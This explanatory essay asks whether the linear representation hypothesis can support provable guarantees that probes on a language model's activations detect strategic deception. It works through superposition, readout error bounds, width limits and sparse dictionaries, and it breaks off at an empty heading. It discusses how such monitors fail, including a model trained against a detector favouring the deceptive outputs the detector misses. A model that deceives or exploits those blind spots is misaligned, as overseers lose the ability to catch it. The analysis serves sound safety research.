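# Stating a representation hypothesis precisely enough to support a guarantee of detecting deception

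## What the hypothesis claims and what a guarantee would promise

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the properties a neural network has extracted from its input, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a film review, correspond to directions in the space of the network's internal states, so that simple arithmetic on those states recovers them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, rely on the hypothesis when they build probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input instead of its text. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

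Researchers hope to use probes to detect deception, since a language model that misleads its users or developers may leave no sign of this in its text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) starts from the hope that strategic deception requires the model to keep track, internally, of both the truth it conceals and the fact that it is deceiving. A probe could then detect this internal information. If the representation hypothesis held for deception in a strict enough form, one could prove that a probe misses at most a stated share of deceptive outputs, rather than only report its score on a test set. Whether such a proof is possible depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims, and the usual wordings leave most of that unspecified.

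### Activations, features and readouts

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for the text so far. This list is the activation at that layer, and the space of all possible lists of that length is activation space. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing, written as a function that gives the property a value. "The text is in Arabic" is a feature with value 1 for Arabic texts and 0 for all others.

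A linear readout, or linear probe, estimates a feature from an activation. It multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + b

Here x is the input, the a's are the entries of its activation, and s(x) is the score. The readout error on x is |s(x) − f(x)|, where f(x) is the true value of the feature.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example of a network that stores colour in only two numbers. Red lies along the first axis and blue along the second, so a purple input has the activation (1, 1). A test for red gives the first entry the weight 1 and the second the weight 0. Its score for purple is 1, which correctly indicates that red is present.

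Two features can fit into two dimensions without overlapping. But networks seem to store many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Let the first feature point along (1, 0) and the second along roughly (0.31, 0.95). When both are active at strength 1, the activation is roughly (1.31, 0.95), and a readout along the first feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of the true value, 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the second feature. Other readout weights can shrink the error for some inputs, but no single choice gives exactly 1 for the first feature alone and exactly 0 for each of the other four alone. Any realistic version of the hypothesis therefore has to allow some readout error.

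### The slogan and its two readings

The popular wording of the hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues described networks as representing features of the input as directions in activation space. Each feature has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. They expected networks to favour this format because most of what a layer does is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. They acknowledged that the word "feature" is a weak spot in this account. They considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they preferred the third definition. They also noted that whether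 a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

The formula describes how features go into an activation, but a detector has to get one of them back out. That is a separate problem: the pentagon's five features fit the formula perfectly, yet no linear readout recovers any of them exactly. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the definition, revisited it in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that it had conflated two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that features are mathematically linear, meaning they add when they occur together and scale with their intensity. He thought the second claim was much deeper. He also suggested a further condition, that a linear function can retrieve a feature's intensity up to some noise. This is the condition that matters for deception detection, but Olah was not confident about how to formalise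 it or whether it belonged in the definition.

The slogan also leaves open how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form, in which all features that a network uses correspond to linear directions, from a weak form, in which some do.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and the best known concerns the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days form a ring in calendar order. To test whether the ring affects a model's answers, the researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", on which Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 answers right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In early layers, replacing the position on the ring with that of another day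 and averaging out the rest of the activation shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire layer from a prompt about the other day. A single direction cannot represent the ring, because it would place Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of a line even though they are neighbours on the ring.

The result is limited because the ring lies in a plane, and a linear readout can still answer a yes-or-no question about any one day. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 and projected onto the direction of Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other four score below zero. A threshold of 0.8 then separates Monday from the other days. Engels and colleagues make the same reservation, calling the feature non-linear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension.

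More recently, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether anything lies between the days on the ring. They pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the ring from an early layer. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Pushing an activation up to halfway towards the next day moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, and they do not call the circle spurious. A defender of the strong form could arguably replace the feature "which day is it" with seven yes-or-no features, each with its own direction. The hypothesis would then survive, but only because the defender changed the list of features after seeing the data.

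The second counterexample is harder to explain away. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks, which carry one state vector from token to token, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. If storage is linear, each position in the sequence should have its own subspace of the state. The researchers searched for such subspaces, swapped the contents of some of them between two sequences, and checked whether the network then repeated the mixed sequence. This worked almost every time with 1,024 numbers in the state and in 91% of cases with 512. It almost never worked with 48 or 64, although these small networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, respectively. The small networks stored the symbols by adding the same set of symbol vectors to the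 state at a different scale for each position, so that the positions were nested like the layers of an onion. Edits that took the scales into account succeeded in 83% and 87% of cases, respectively.

Decimal notation has the same property. The number 273 holds three digits at three scales, and no rule that multiplies by a fixed weight and adds a constant gives the middle digit of every three-digit number. The experiment is enough to refute a claim about all features of all networks, but it is poor evidence about how a large language model stores anything, because it used tiny networks on an artificial task and the larger ones did develop linear subspaces.

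Neither experiment is evidence against the weak form. As Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can reply that any non-linear feature was not one of the "some". One solid example establishes the weak form, however many other features turn out to be non-linear. Smith called it well supported, and later explained this as meaning that one can often, fairly uncontroversially, find networks representing something with a linear direction. That seems right, but it implies nothing about deception, so it can't support a guarantee. The strong form would imply that deception is linearly readable, if deception is a feature at all, but the strong form is false. A guarantee needs a claim about deception itself, or about a class of features that can be shown to include deception.

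### Deception and the two ways to be wrong about it

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. This definition excludes simple errors, such as a wrong answer about an event after the end of the model's training data. The model's activations need not mark such an answer as false. The definition also excludes deliberate falsehoods that aren't meant to deceive, such as a villain's lies in a story the user requested. The paper also distinguishes conditioned responses from strategic deception. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be producing a trained response without aiming to make Alice believe anything. True statements can be deceptive under this definition if the model selects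 them in order to mislead.

Deciding which outputs meet the definition is hard because it requires judging the model's beliefs and goals. Suppose for now that every output has a correct label. Deception is then a feature with value 1 on deceptive outputs and 0 on honest ones. "Honest" here means only "not deceptive", so it includes mistakes and fiction.

A detector computes a score for each output and flags the output if the score reaches a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of deceptive outputs that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the miss rate and raise the false-alarm rate.

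Papers on probes often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. The curve plots the share of deceptive outputs caught against the share of honest outputs flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn deceptive output scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still consistently miss some deceptive outputs. Suppose 99% of deceptive outputs score above every honest output and the remaining 1% score below every honest output. The AUROC is 0.99, but to catch any of the remaining 1%, the detector would have to flag every honest output too.

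A soundness bound is a proved upper limit on the miss rate, given stated assumptions. Such a bound is easy to get on its own, because a detector that flags every output has a miss rate of zero and needs no assumptions about activations. That detector is useless, so a usable guarantee must also limit false alarms. How strictly it must limit them depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are deceptive. If 1,000 of a million outputs are deceptive, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that 9,990 honest outputs are flagged, about ten for every deceptive output.

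### The simplest guarantee

Suppose that some linear readout s estimates the deception feature f with an error of at most e on every input in some stated set:

|s(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every x in the set.

This error limit is uniform, meaning that every score in the set is within e of its correct value. Honest cases have the value 0, so they score between −e and e, while deceptive cases have the value 1 and score between 1 − e and 1 + e. If e is below 1/2, every honest score is below 1/2 and every deceptive score is above it, so a detector with its threshold at 1/2 makes no mistakes on the set.

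With e = 0.3, honest scores run from −0.3 to 0.3 and deceptive scores from 0.7 to 1.3, so any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 works as well as 1/2.

With e = 0.6, honest outputs may score as high as 0.6 and deceptive outputs as low as 0.4, so a threshold of 1/2 no longer guarantees anything. Every deceptive output could score 0.45, and the detector would miss them all. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 guarantees a miss rate of zero again, because no deceptive output can score below 1 − e = 0.4. However, the detector then also flags honest outputs that score between 0.4 and 0.6. The error limit allows anywhere from none to all of the honest outputs to score in that range, so the proportion has to be measured. At e = 1, the safe threshold is 0, and the detector flags even honest outputs that the readout scores perfectly.

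A threshold t rules out misses if t is at most 1 − e and rules out false alarms if t is greater than e, so it can rule out both only when e is below 1/2. When e = 1/2, an honest and a deceptive output may both score exactly 1/2, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate them.

The proof takes only two lines, and its assumption is nearly the same as its conclusion. If any linear readout with bounded scores leaves a gap between honest and deceptive cases, we can shift the scores so that the middle of the gap falls at 1/2, then shrink them towards 1/2 until they all lie between 0 and 1. The error is then below 1/2 everywhere. On the idealised weekday ring, for instance, the best linear readout of "is it Monday" gives Monday a score of 0.60 and no other day more than 0.40. Its error is as large as 0.40, but a cut at 1/2 still classifies every day correctly. Assuming a uniform error below 1/2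 therefore amounts to assuming that one fixed cut separates all deceptive cases in the set from all honest ones. The only difficulty in establishing the guarantee is justifying that assumption for a real model.

### What a precise statement has to fix

It matters exactly which concept the claim is about. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. On the same board positions, probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. "This output is deceptive", "this statement is false" and "someone instructed the model to lie" are likewise three different features, so a result for one does not establish the same result for the others.

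The statement must also name the model and the layer. The survey finds that the theorems that derive linear structure concern the last layer, just before the model outputs its next word, while in experiments probes and interventions tend to do best in the middle layers. These theorems therefore don't support a probe on a middle layer. A new model, with its own training data and architecture, needs its own evidence.

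The threshold argument covers only the chosen set of inputs, so a deceptive output on any other input can get any score. Choosing a narrower set makes the assumption easier to believe but the guarantee less useful. FAR.AI's team, who are optimistic about probes, consider it an under-explored question how one could be confident that a probe trained on one distribution of inputs will work on another.

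The kind of error must also be explicit. A uniform limit on the error holds for every input, and the proof above relies on this. Experiments usually measure the average error over some distribution of inputs, and that average can be small even when a rare kind of input, perhaps deception, gets badly wrong scores.

Finally, the hypothesis must specify the order of its quantifiers, which informal statements tend to leave unclear. The claim that one readout works for every input is strong. If the readout may differ for each input, the claim is trivially true, because one can choose the constant 1 for each deceptive input and the constant 0 for each honest one. An intermediate claim allows one readout for each kind of conversation. This is not trivial, but a detector built on it must first recognise the kind of conversation, and the error limit no longer holds if it applies the wrong readout.

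## A claim about every feature, with worst-case error

The strictest version of the hypothesis covers every feature, gives each one a single fixed readout, and bounds the readout error on every input in a stated set. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formalizes this version and derives how many dimensions a layer needs to satisfy it. If a model satisfied it and deception were one of the model's features, some linear readout would be accurate for deception on all those inputs, even if nobody had studied how the model represents deception.

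### Storing a feature and reading it back

In a layer that has d dimensions and stores m features, let zᵢ(x) be the value of feature i on the text x. Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. One is linear representation, which is Elhage and colleagues' formula. It says that the activation is the sum of the features' representation vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by the value of its feature. This sum is Az, where A is the matrix with the vectors aᵢ as its columns and z is the vector of feature values.

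Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a linear readout. Its weights form the probe vector bᵢ, and its score is the weighted sum ⟨bᵢ, Az⟩. The readout recovers the feature within e on a set of inputs S if

|⟨bᵢ, Az(x)⟩ − zᵢ(x)| < e for every x in S.

Garg and colleagues treat the value of a feature as depending only on the text, so features exist independently of any model. Strategic deception doesn't quite fit this, since it depends on what the model believes and wants. One can still write it as a function of the text for a fixed model, because the text determines that model's activations, but the function differs between models.

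The pentagon of five features satisfies the first claim but not the second, at least if the readouts must be exact. If only one feature is active at a time, a non-linear rule can recover every value exactly by finding which of the five directions the activation lies along and measuring its length. A classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to rebuild a signal from few measurements, extends this to larger cases. If at most k of the m features are active, a width of k log(m/k), up to a constant factor, is enough to recover all m values exactly. The recovery rule searches all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed activation for the one with the smallest total strength. It has to repeat this search for each activation, so it isn't a readout with fixed weights.

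### Interference and the width that keeps it small

Writing out the readout shows where its error comes from:

⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + (the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j)

If ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is 1, the first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. A feature j raises the score for feature i if ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is positive and lowers it if ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is negative. In a deception detector, raising the score on an honest output can cause a false alarm, and lowering it on a deceptive output can cause a miss.

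Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another feature's representation vector. Two representation vectors can overlap without any interference. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the feature "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly. Garg and colleagues also construct a case in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and the readouts still work, because the vectors share a large component that barely overlaps with the probe vectors. One therefore has to check the probe vector for deception against the representation vectors of the model's other features. It is not enough to check that deception's own representation vector is nearly perpendicular to them.

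Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m keeps interference below e for all features and all inputs with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Their construction is simple. Each entry of each representation vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, and each probe vector equals its representation vector. Every vector then has length 1. The overlap between two different vectors is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to 0. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such averages stray, gives a chance of at most 2exp(−du²/2) that the overlap exceeds u in size. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds u is at most m²exp(−du²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for the width gives

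d = (2/u²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

At most k active features interfere with any readout, and each adds or subtracts less than u, so the total error is below ku. With u = e/k, it is below e.

Suppose there are a million features and e = 0.5. Because the error stays strictly below e, this is just small enough for a threshold of 1/2 to separate all honest from all deceptive cases. Setting δ = 1/2 gives an even chance of success, which is enough to show that suitable vectors exist. The formula then gives a width of about 8,160 for 6 active features, 22,700 for 10, and 2.3 million for 100. With 100 active features, it would be better to give each feature its own dimension, which needs only a million dimensions and causes no interference. A layer with 4,096 dimensions, a common size, satisfies the formula only up to 4 active features.

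The required width depends far less on the total number of features than on the number active at once. With 6 active features, going from a million features to a billion raises the required width from 8,160 to about 12,100. Garg and colleagues therefore stress that a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its width, which supports the idea of superposition. For a detector, though, the number of active features is more worrying, because the required width grows with the square of that number.

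### Why a better arrangement would not help much

Garg and colleagues prove that every choice of representation and probe vectors needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k). This matches the sufficient width apart from logarithmic factors, so no other construction can improve much on the random one.

The proof starts from the table of all the numbers ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, with one row for each probe vector and one column for each representation vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to respond to its own feature. The table has rank at most d, so d rows are enough to build all the others by scaling and adding. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry is large, and at least one pair of features interferes.

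To reach a contradiction, the proof needs many features that interfere with the same readout, so a single interfering pair isn't enough. Applying Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k+1) features shows that each group contains a pair whose interference exceeds e/k. These pairs form a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere by more than e/k. Since every group of that size contains a line, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many lines overall, and so at least 2k other features each interfere with some readout by more than e/k. At least k of these shift its score in the same direction. An input on which exactly k such features are fully active shifts the score by more than k · e/k = e, which breaks the error limit.

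The theorem requires e to be larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. For a million features and e = 0.5, the theorem applies only up to k = 36.

A detector needs only a threshold that separates the cases where the feature is present from those where it is absent, not accurate scores. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and each readout exceeds its own threshold exactly when its feature is present. Garg and colleagues show that this weaker requirement still needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k), which they state for k below √m. The argument is nearly the same, except that the combined interference now pushes the score of an absent feature over its threshold. Adding a constant to the readout makes no difference, because it only moves the threshold. Passing the score through an increasing function, as the neurons of a network do, doesn't help either. Such a function preserves the order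 of the scores, so if a threshold works after the function, some threshold works before it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering a million features, with 100 active, takes about 920 dimensions if recovery is non-linear and about 20,000 if it is linear. The paper notes that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures are only indicative, because they come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. For those values, the lower bound for graded features also applies only if e is above 2.2, which would be useless for a detector, so the linear figure has to rest on the version for features that are 0 or 1. The growth with k² is well established, but nobody can yet derive from it the exact number of features at which a given model fails.

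### All inputs or almost all inputs

The required width grows quadratically with k because the error bound must hold for every input. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. If all k active features shift a score the same way, the total shift is about k/√d, and keeping it below e takes a width d of order k²/e². If the signs are mixed, most of the shifts cancel and the total is only about √k/√d, so a width of order k/e² is enough.

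Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, worked out this typical case. For one fixed set of k active features, with all representation vectors drawn at random, the chance that interference shifts a given readout by t or more is at most 2exp(−t²d/2k), where d is the width. For t = 0.5, d = 8,192 and k = 100, this bound is about 7 in 100,000. The corresponding construction for all inputs handles only 6 active features at nearly the same width.

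That chance is for one readout. With a million readouts, up to about 70 could be off by 0.5 or more on the same input. For at least an even chance that all million are accurate on that input, Vompa's bound requires a width of about 12,200, compared with 2.3 million for accuracy on every input. Vompa compared predicted with simulated failure rates for up to 24 active features and 4,096 features in total, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The predicted and simulated rates grew closer as failures became rare, so the theory describes random directions well.

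The same random directions can produce much larger errors when someone can choose the input. At a width of 8,192, the overlap between a given readout and another feature is usually about 0.01, but among a million features, some overlap much more by chance. A rough calculation with the normal distribution suggests that the 100 features with the largest positive overlap would together add about 4.4 to the score of an absent feature. About eleven of them would add 0.5. The readout is therefore accurate on almost every combination of 100 features but badly wrong on a few, every time they occur.

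How much this matters depends on whether such combinations occur in deceptive outputs. The claim about all inputs covers every combination of k features, most of which probably correspond to no text anyone would write. Requiring a width of millions to cover them seems unreasonable. Vompa's bound applies to any input chosen without regard to the directions, so if the directions were random, it would hold for deceptive outputs as well as honest ones.

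In a real network, training sets the directions in response to which features occur together. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" may end up with similar directions for this reason. The features that tend to accompany deception might likewise overlap with it systematically, and then the overlaps wouldn't cancel. Vompa calls the connection between these theorems and language models speculative and says it is unknown how much the models use linear accessibility. Training a model against a detector adds a further problem, because it may favour the deceptive outputs that the detector gets wrong, and the inputs would then depend on the directions.

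Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that, even without an adversary, a linear probe can be perfect on the feature combinations in its training data and fail on a missing one. In their setup, the training data include the first of three features with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Suppose a deception readout gives 1 for deception alone, and a feature absent from the deceptive training examples shifts the score by −0.8. A deceptive output with that feature then scores 0.2, so a threshold of 1/2 misses it.

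They propose replacing linear readouts with a search for the sparse set of features behind each activation. When they supplied the true representation vectors of their artificial data, this search recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. It did much worse with vectors learned from data, because many of those pointed in substantially wrong directions. Nobody knows the true vectors for a real model, so non-linear recovery does not yet make a guarantee easier to obtain.

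### A claim limited to deception

A deception detector needs only one accurate readout, and the lower bound doesn't rule that out. This is an inference from Garg and colleagues' proof, not a result they state. The proof shows that some feature has heavy interference when a layer is too narrow, but it gives no way to choose which feature.

A layer can reserve one dimension for deception, with the representation vectors of all other features having a zero in that position. A readout that uses only this dimension then recovers deception with no error on every input, no matter how many other features the layer stores or how many are active. The other features share the remaining d − 1 dimensions. If these interfere badly enough with one another, the claim about every feature is false, while the claim about deception is still true with e = 0. Evidence that a model has too few dimensions for the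 claim about every feature, or that some of its features are hard to read, therefore does not refute the claim about deception.

The lower bound limits how many features a layer's readouts can recover within e on every input. The theorem also applies to the set of features recovered this accurately, restricted to inputs on which no other features are active, so the layer must be wide enough for that set. If a layer has three-quarters of the width that the proof's formula requires for a million features with 10 active and e = 0.5, at most about 80,000 of those features can be recovered within e on every input, and the remaining 92% or more each exceed that error on at least one input.

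Deception could be among the 8%, but a feature picked at random probably wouldn't be, so the claim about deception needs its own evidence. Training might protect the deception feature if later layers depended on a precise reading of it, though this is a guess about how models work, and nothing in the geometry supports it.

The narrow claim also assumes much less. It requires only that one set of weights gives a score within e of the correct value on every input in S, however the model stores everything else. The activation doesn't have to be a sum of feature vectors. If the sum formula holds, the other active features together must shift the deception score by less than e. A guarantee of detecting deception should start from the narrow claim, because covering the other features makes the assumption much stronger without lowering the miss rate.

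### What the wider claim would provide

The wide and narrow claims both imply that a good probe vector exists, but neither gives a method for finding it. Under the narrow claim, one has to fit the readout to examples labelled as deceptive or honest, and the labels may be wrong or the examples unrepresentative. The wide claim has an advantage here, because if the whole activation is a sum of a few feature vectors, one might recover those vectors from unlabelled activations and then look for deception among them.

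Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, study when this is possible. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K vectors from a fixed list, with non-negative strengths, and that different sets of strengths never produce nearly the same activation. They call such a list, together with the rule that assigns strengths to each text, a dictionary. Their assumptions keep the earlier paper's linear representation but drop linear accessibility, because they allow any method of recovering the strengths.

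Their first theorem is that the dictionary is unique under a condition called K-richness. For each set of K features, there must be texts on which only features from that set are active, and the strengths on these texts must vary so widely that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. Any other dictionary that describes all the activations exactly then either has at least as many entries and needs more of them for some texts, or has fewer entries but needs at least 2K of them for some text. If deception were one of the features in the original dictionary, its direction would be a property of the model rather than a product of the method used to find it, but researchers would still have to recognise which entry it was.

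K-richness is a strong condition because it requires deception to occur with every set of K − 1 other features, including absurd ones. No finite collection of texts satisfies it when K is 2 or more, since finitely many lines through the origin, one for each text, contain all the strengths. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case that real data can at best approximate.

Real activations also don't fit the sum exactly. Vompa trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary from activations, on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. The autoencoder approximated each activation by a sum with 32 active dictionary entries, and these sums accounted for 99.9% of the variance. But when Vompa replaced the activations with the sums, the model's prediction loss rose from 1.98 to about 2.08, so the missing 0.1% contained something that the model used. A better dictionary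 might have captured it. Even so, a remainder that is small on average could matter for a rare feature.

Peng and colleagues' second theorem deals with dictionaries that are too small to hold all the features. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of feature i, meaning the share of inputs in the training data on which it is active. For a dictionary with m entries, let T(m) be the sum of the prevalences of all features after the m most common ones. If the dictionary fits the data nearly as well as any dictionary of its size can, it recovers every feature for which

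pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

The constant C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so small dictionaries recover the most common features and larger ones also recover rarer features. The theorem also assumes that the strengths vary smoothly and that no feature always occurs together with another. If two features always co-occurred in the training data, no method could tell them apart.

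The researchers used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published formal proofs that a computer can check, so the main doubt is whether the assumptions hold for real models. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on about 90 million text representations from each of two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. If dictionaries recover true features in order of prevalence, most entries of a small dictionary should reappear in all the larger ones. The researchers counted an entry as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a matching direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of entries were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron.

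This result is better than many would have expected, because researchers had found that sparse autoencoders learn different features when only the random starting point changes. Persistence was lower in larger dictionaries. At 32,768 entries, it fell to 48.5% and 38.9%, even though these entries had to match only two larger dictionaries instead of five. A second Gemini dictionary of that size, trained from another starting point, shared only 54.5% of its directions with the first. Prevalence predicted which entries would persist, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92 in the dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 entries. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern also means that rare entries are less stable.

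The directions a dictionary finds also depend on its training data. Dictionaries of 16,384 entries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually 0%.

All these tests used embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. These models don't converse or pursue goals, so they have no deception of their own to represent, though they may well represent that a text is about lying. Peng and colleagues leave the activations of text-generating models to future work.

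Even if the theory holds for such models, it guarantees little about a feature as rare as deception is likely to be. Suppose prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then roughly 1/m times the prevalence of the most common feature. If deception ranks 10,000th, the theorem guarantees its recovery only in a dictionary with at least 100 million times C entries, where C is an unknown constant greater than 1. This guarantee is probably too pessimistic, because Peng and colleagues recovered many more features in simulations than it covers. A smaller dictionary might contain a deception entry by luck or because the theorem is loose, but the theory wouldn't justify assuming that it does.

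A dictionary's general entry for a feature can also fail on particular kinds of that feature. Peng and colleagues examined entries for words beginning with "a". In a Gemini dictionary with 2,048 entries, the general entry responded to only 24% of words beginning with "ab", because a separate entry responded to most of them instead. In the dictionary with 131,072 entries, the general entry responded to 95% of them. This failure disappeared when the researchers allowed more active entries per text in the smaller dictionaries. If a dictionary treated kinds of deception in the same way, a detector based on its general deception entry would miss most cases of any kind that had its own entry.

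Prevalence is defined over the dictionary's training data, so researchers could raise the prevalence of deception by adding many deceptive examples. They would then need a reliable way to collect such examples, which is the difficulty that learning from unlabelled activations was supposed to avoid. The examples would also have to be varied. If every deceptive example in the data were a role-play exercise, for instance, deception would never occur without role-play, and the theorem's assumptions would fail for the deception feature.

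## A claim about one feature, with average error

The narrow claim about deception still requires a limit on the readout's error for every input in a set, but experiments usually measure average error. Most evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that a readout of one feature is accurate on average over a stated distribution of texts. Whether that limits the miss rate depends on how rare deception is and how researchers chose the readout.

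### Concepts as pairs of words

A widely cited formal treatment of single concepts doesn't mention error. It starts from how a language model chooses its next word. Let λ(x) be the activation at the model's last layer for the text x, and let γ(y) be a fixed vector for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that the next word is y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

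*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any aspect of the output that can be changed on its own, such as whether it refers to a man or a woman. The paper specifies a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that aspect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman".

They distinguish three readings of the hypothesis. On the subspace reading, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one direction v. On the measurement reading, a linear readout of the activation gives the log-odds of one value of the concept against the other. On the intervention reading, adding a fixed steering vector to the activation changes that concept in the output without changing others.

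Measurement follows from the subspace reading in one line. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = c λ(x)·v,

where the positive number c depends on the pair but v does not. The same direction therefore reads the concept for every pair. Intervention needs another vector, u, which has a positive product with v and a zero product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently, such as the language of the output. Adding u to the activation makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds between "king" and the French "roi".

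Ordinary geometry can't relate u to v. Doubling the first entry of every word vector and halving the first entry of every activation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. Training therefore doesn't determine the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues choose a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. In this geometry, one vector represents a concept for both reading and steering. They compute u by multiplying v by the inverse of the word vectors' covariance matrix.

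They tested 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". The evidence for the new geometry is weaker, since Lee and colleagues cite later work in which even random concepts were nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

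### Deception has no fixed pair of words

Park and colleagues assume that the output word determines the concept's value, as "king" does for gender. But no word is deceptive in every context. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is safe. If the model believes it is, "yes" is honest and "no" is deceptive. If the model believes it is unsafe, the reverse is true. The subspace reading would then require γ(no) − γ(yes) and γ(yes) − γ(no) to be positive multiples of the same direction, which is impossible because they point in opposite directions. The readout for this pair predicts whether the model will answer "yes", but not whether "yes" would be a lie.

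The intervention reading has the same problem, because it defines the probability of a concept through the same output words. Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untruthful. Even the whole sentence isn't enough to identify deception, since the same sentence may be an honest mistake in one conversation and a deception in another.

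The theory also covers only the last layer, where the formula for word probabilities applies. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, but still only for the last layer.

Nguyen and Leng replace the word pairs with pairs of contrasting prompts. They subtract one activation from the other in each pair, scale the differences to equal length and add them up. The method works at any layer and for concepts such as truthfulness. However, it assumes that the differences scatter symmetrically around a true concept direction, and it gives no bound on how often a readout along that direction is wrong.

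### A definition with a tolerance

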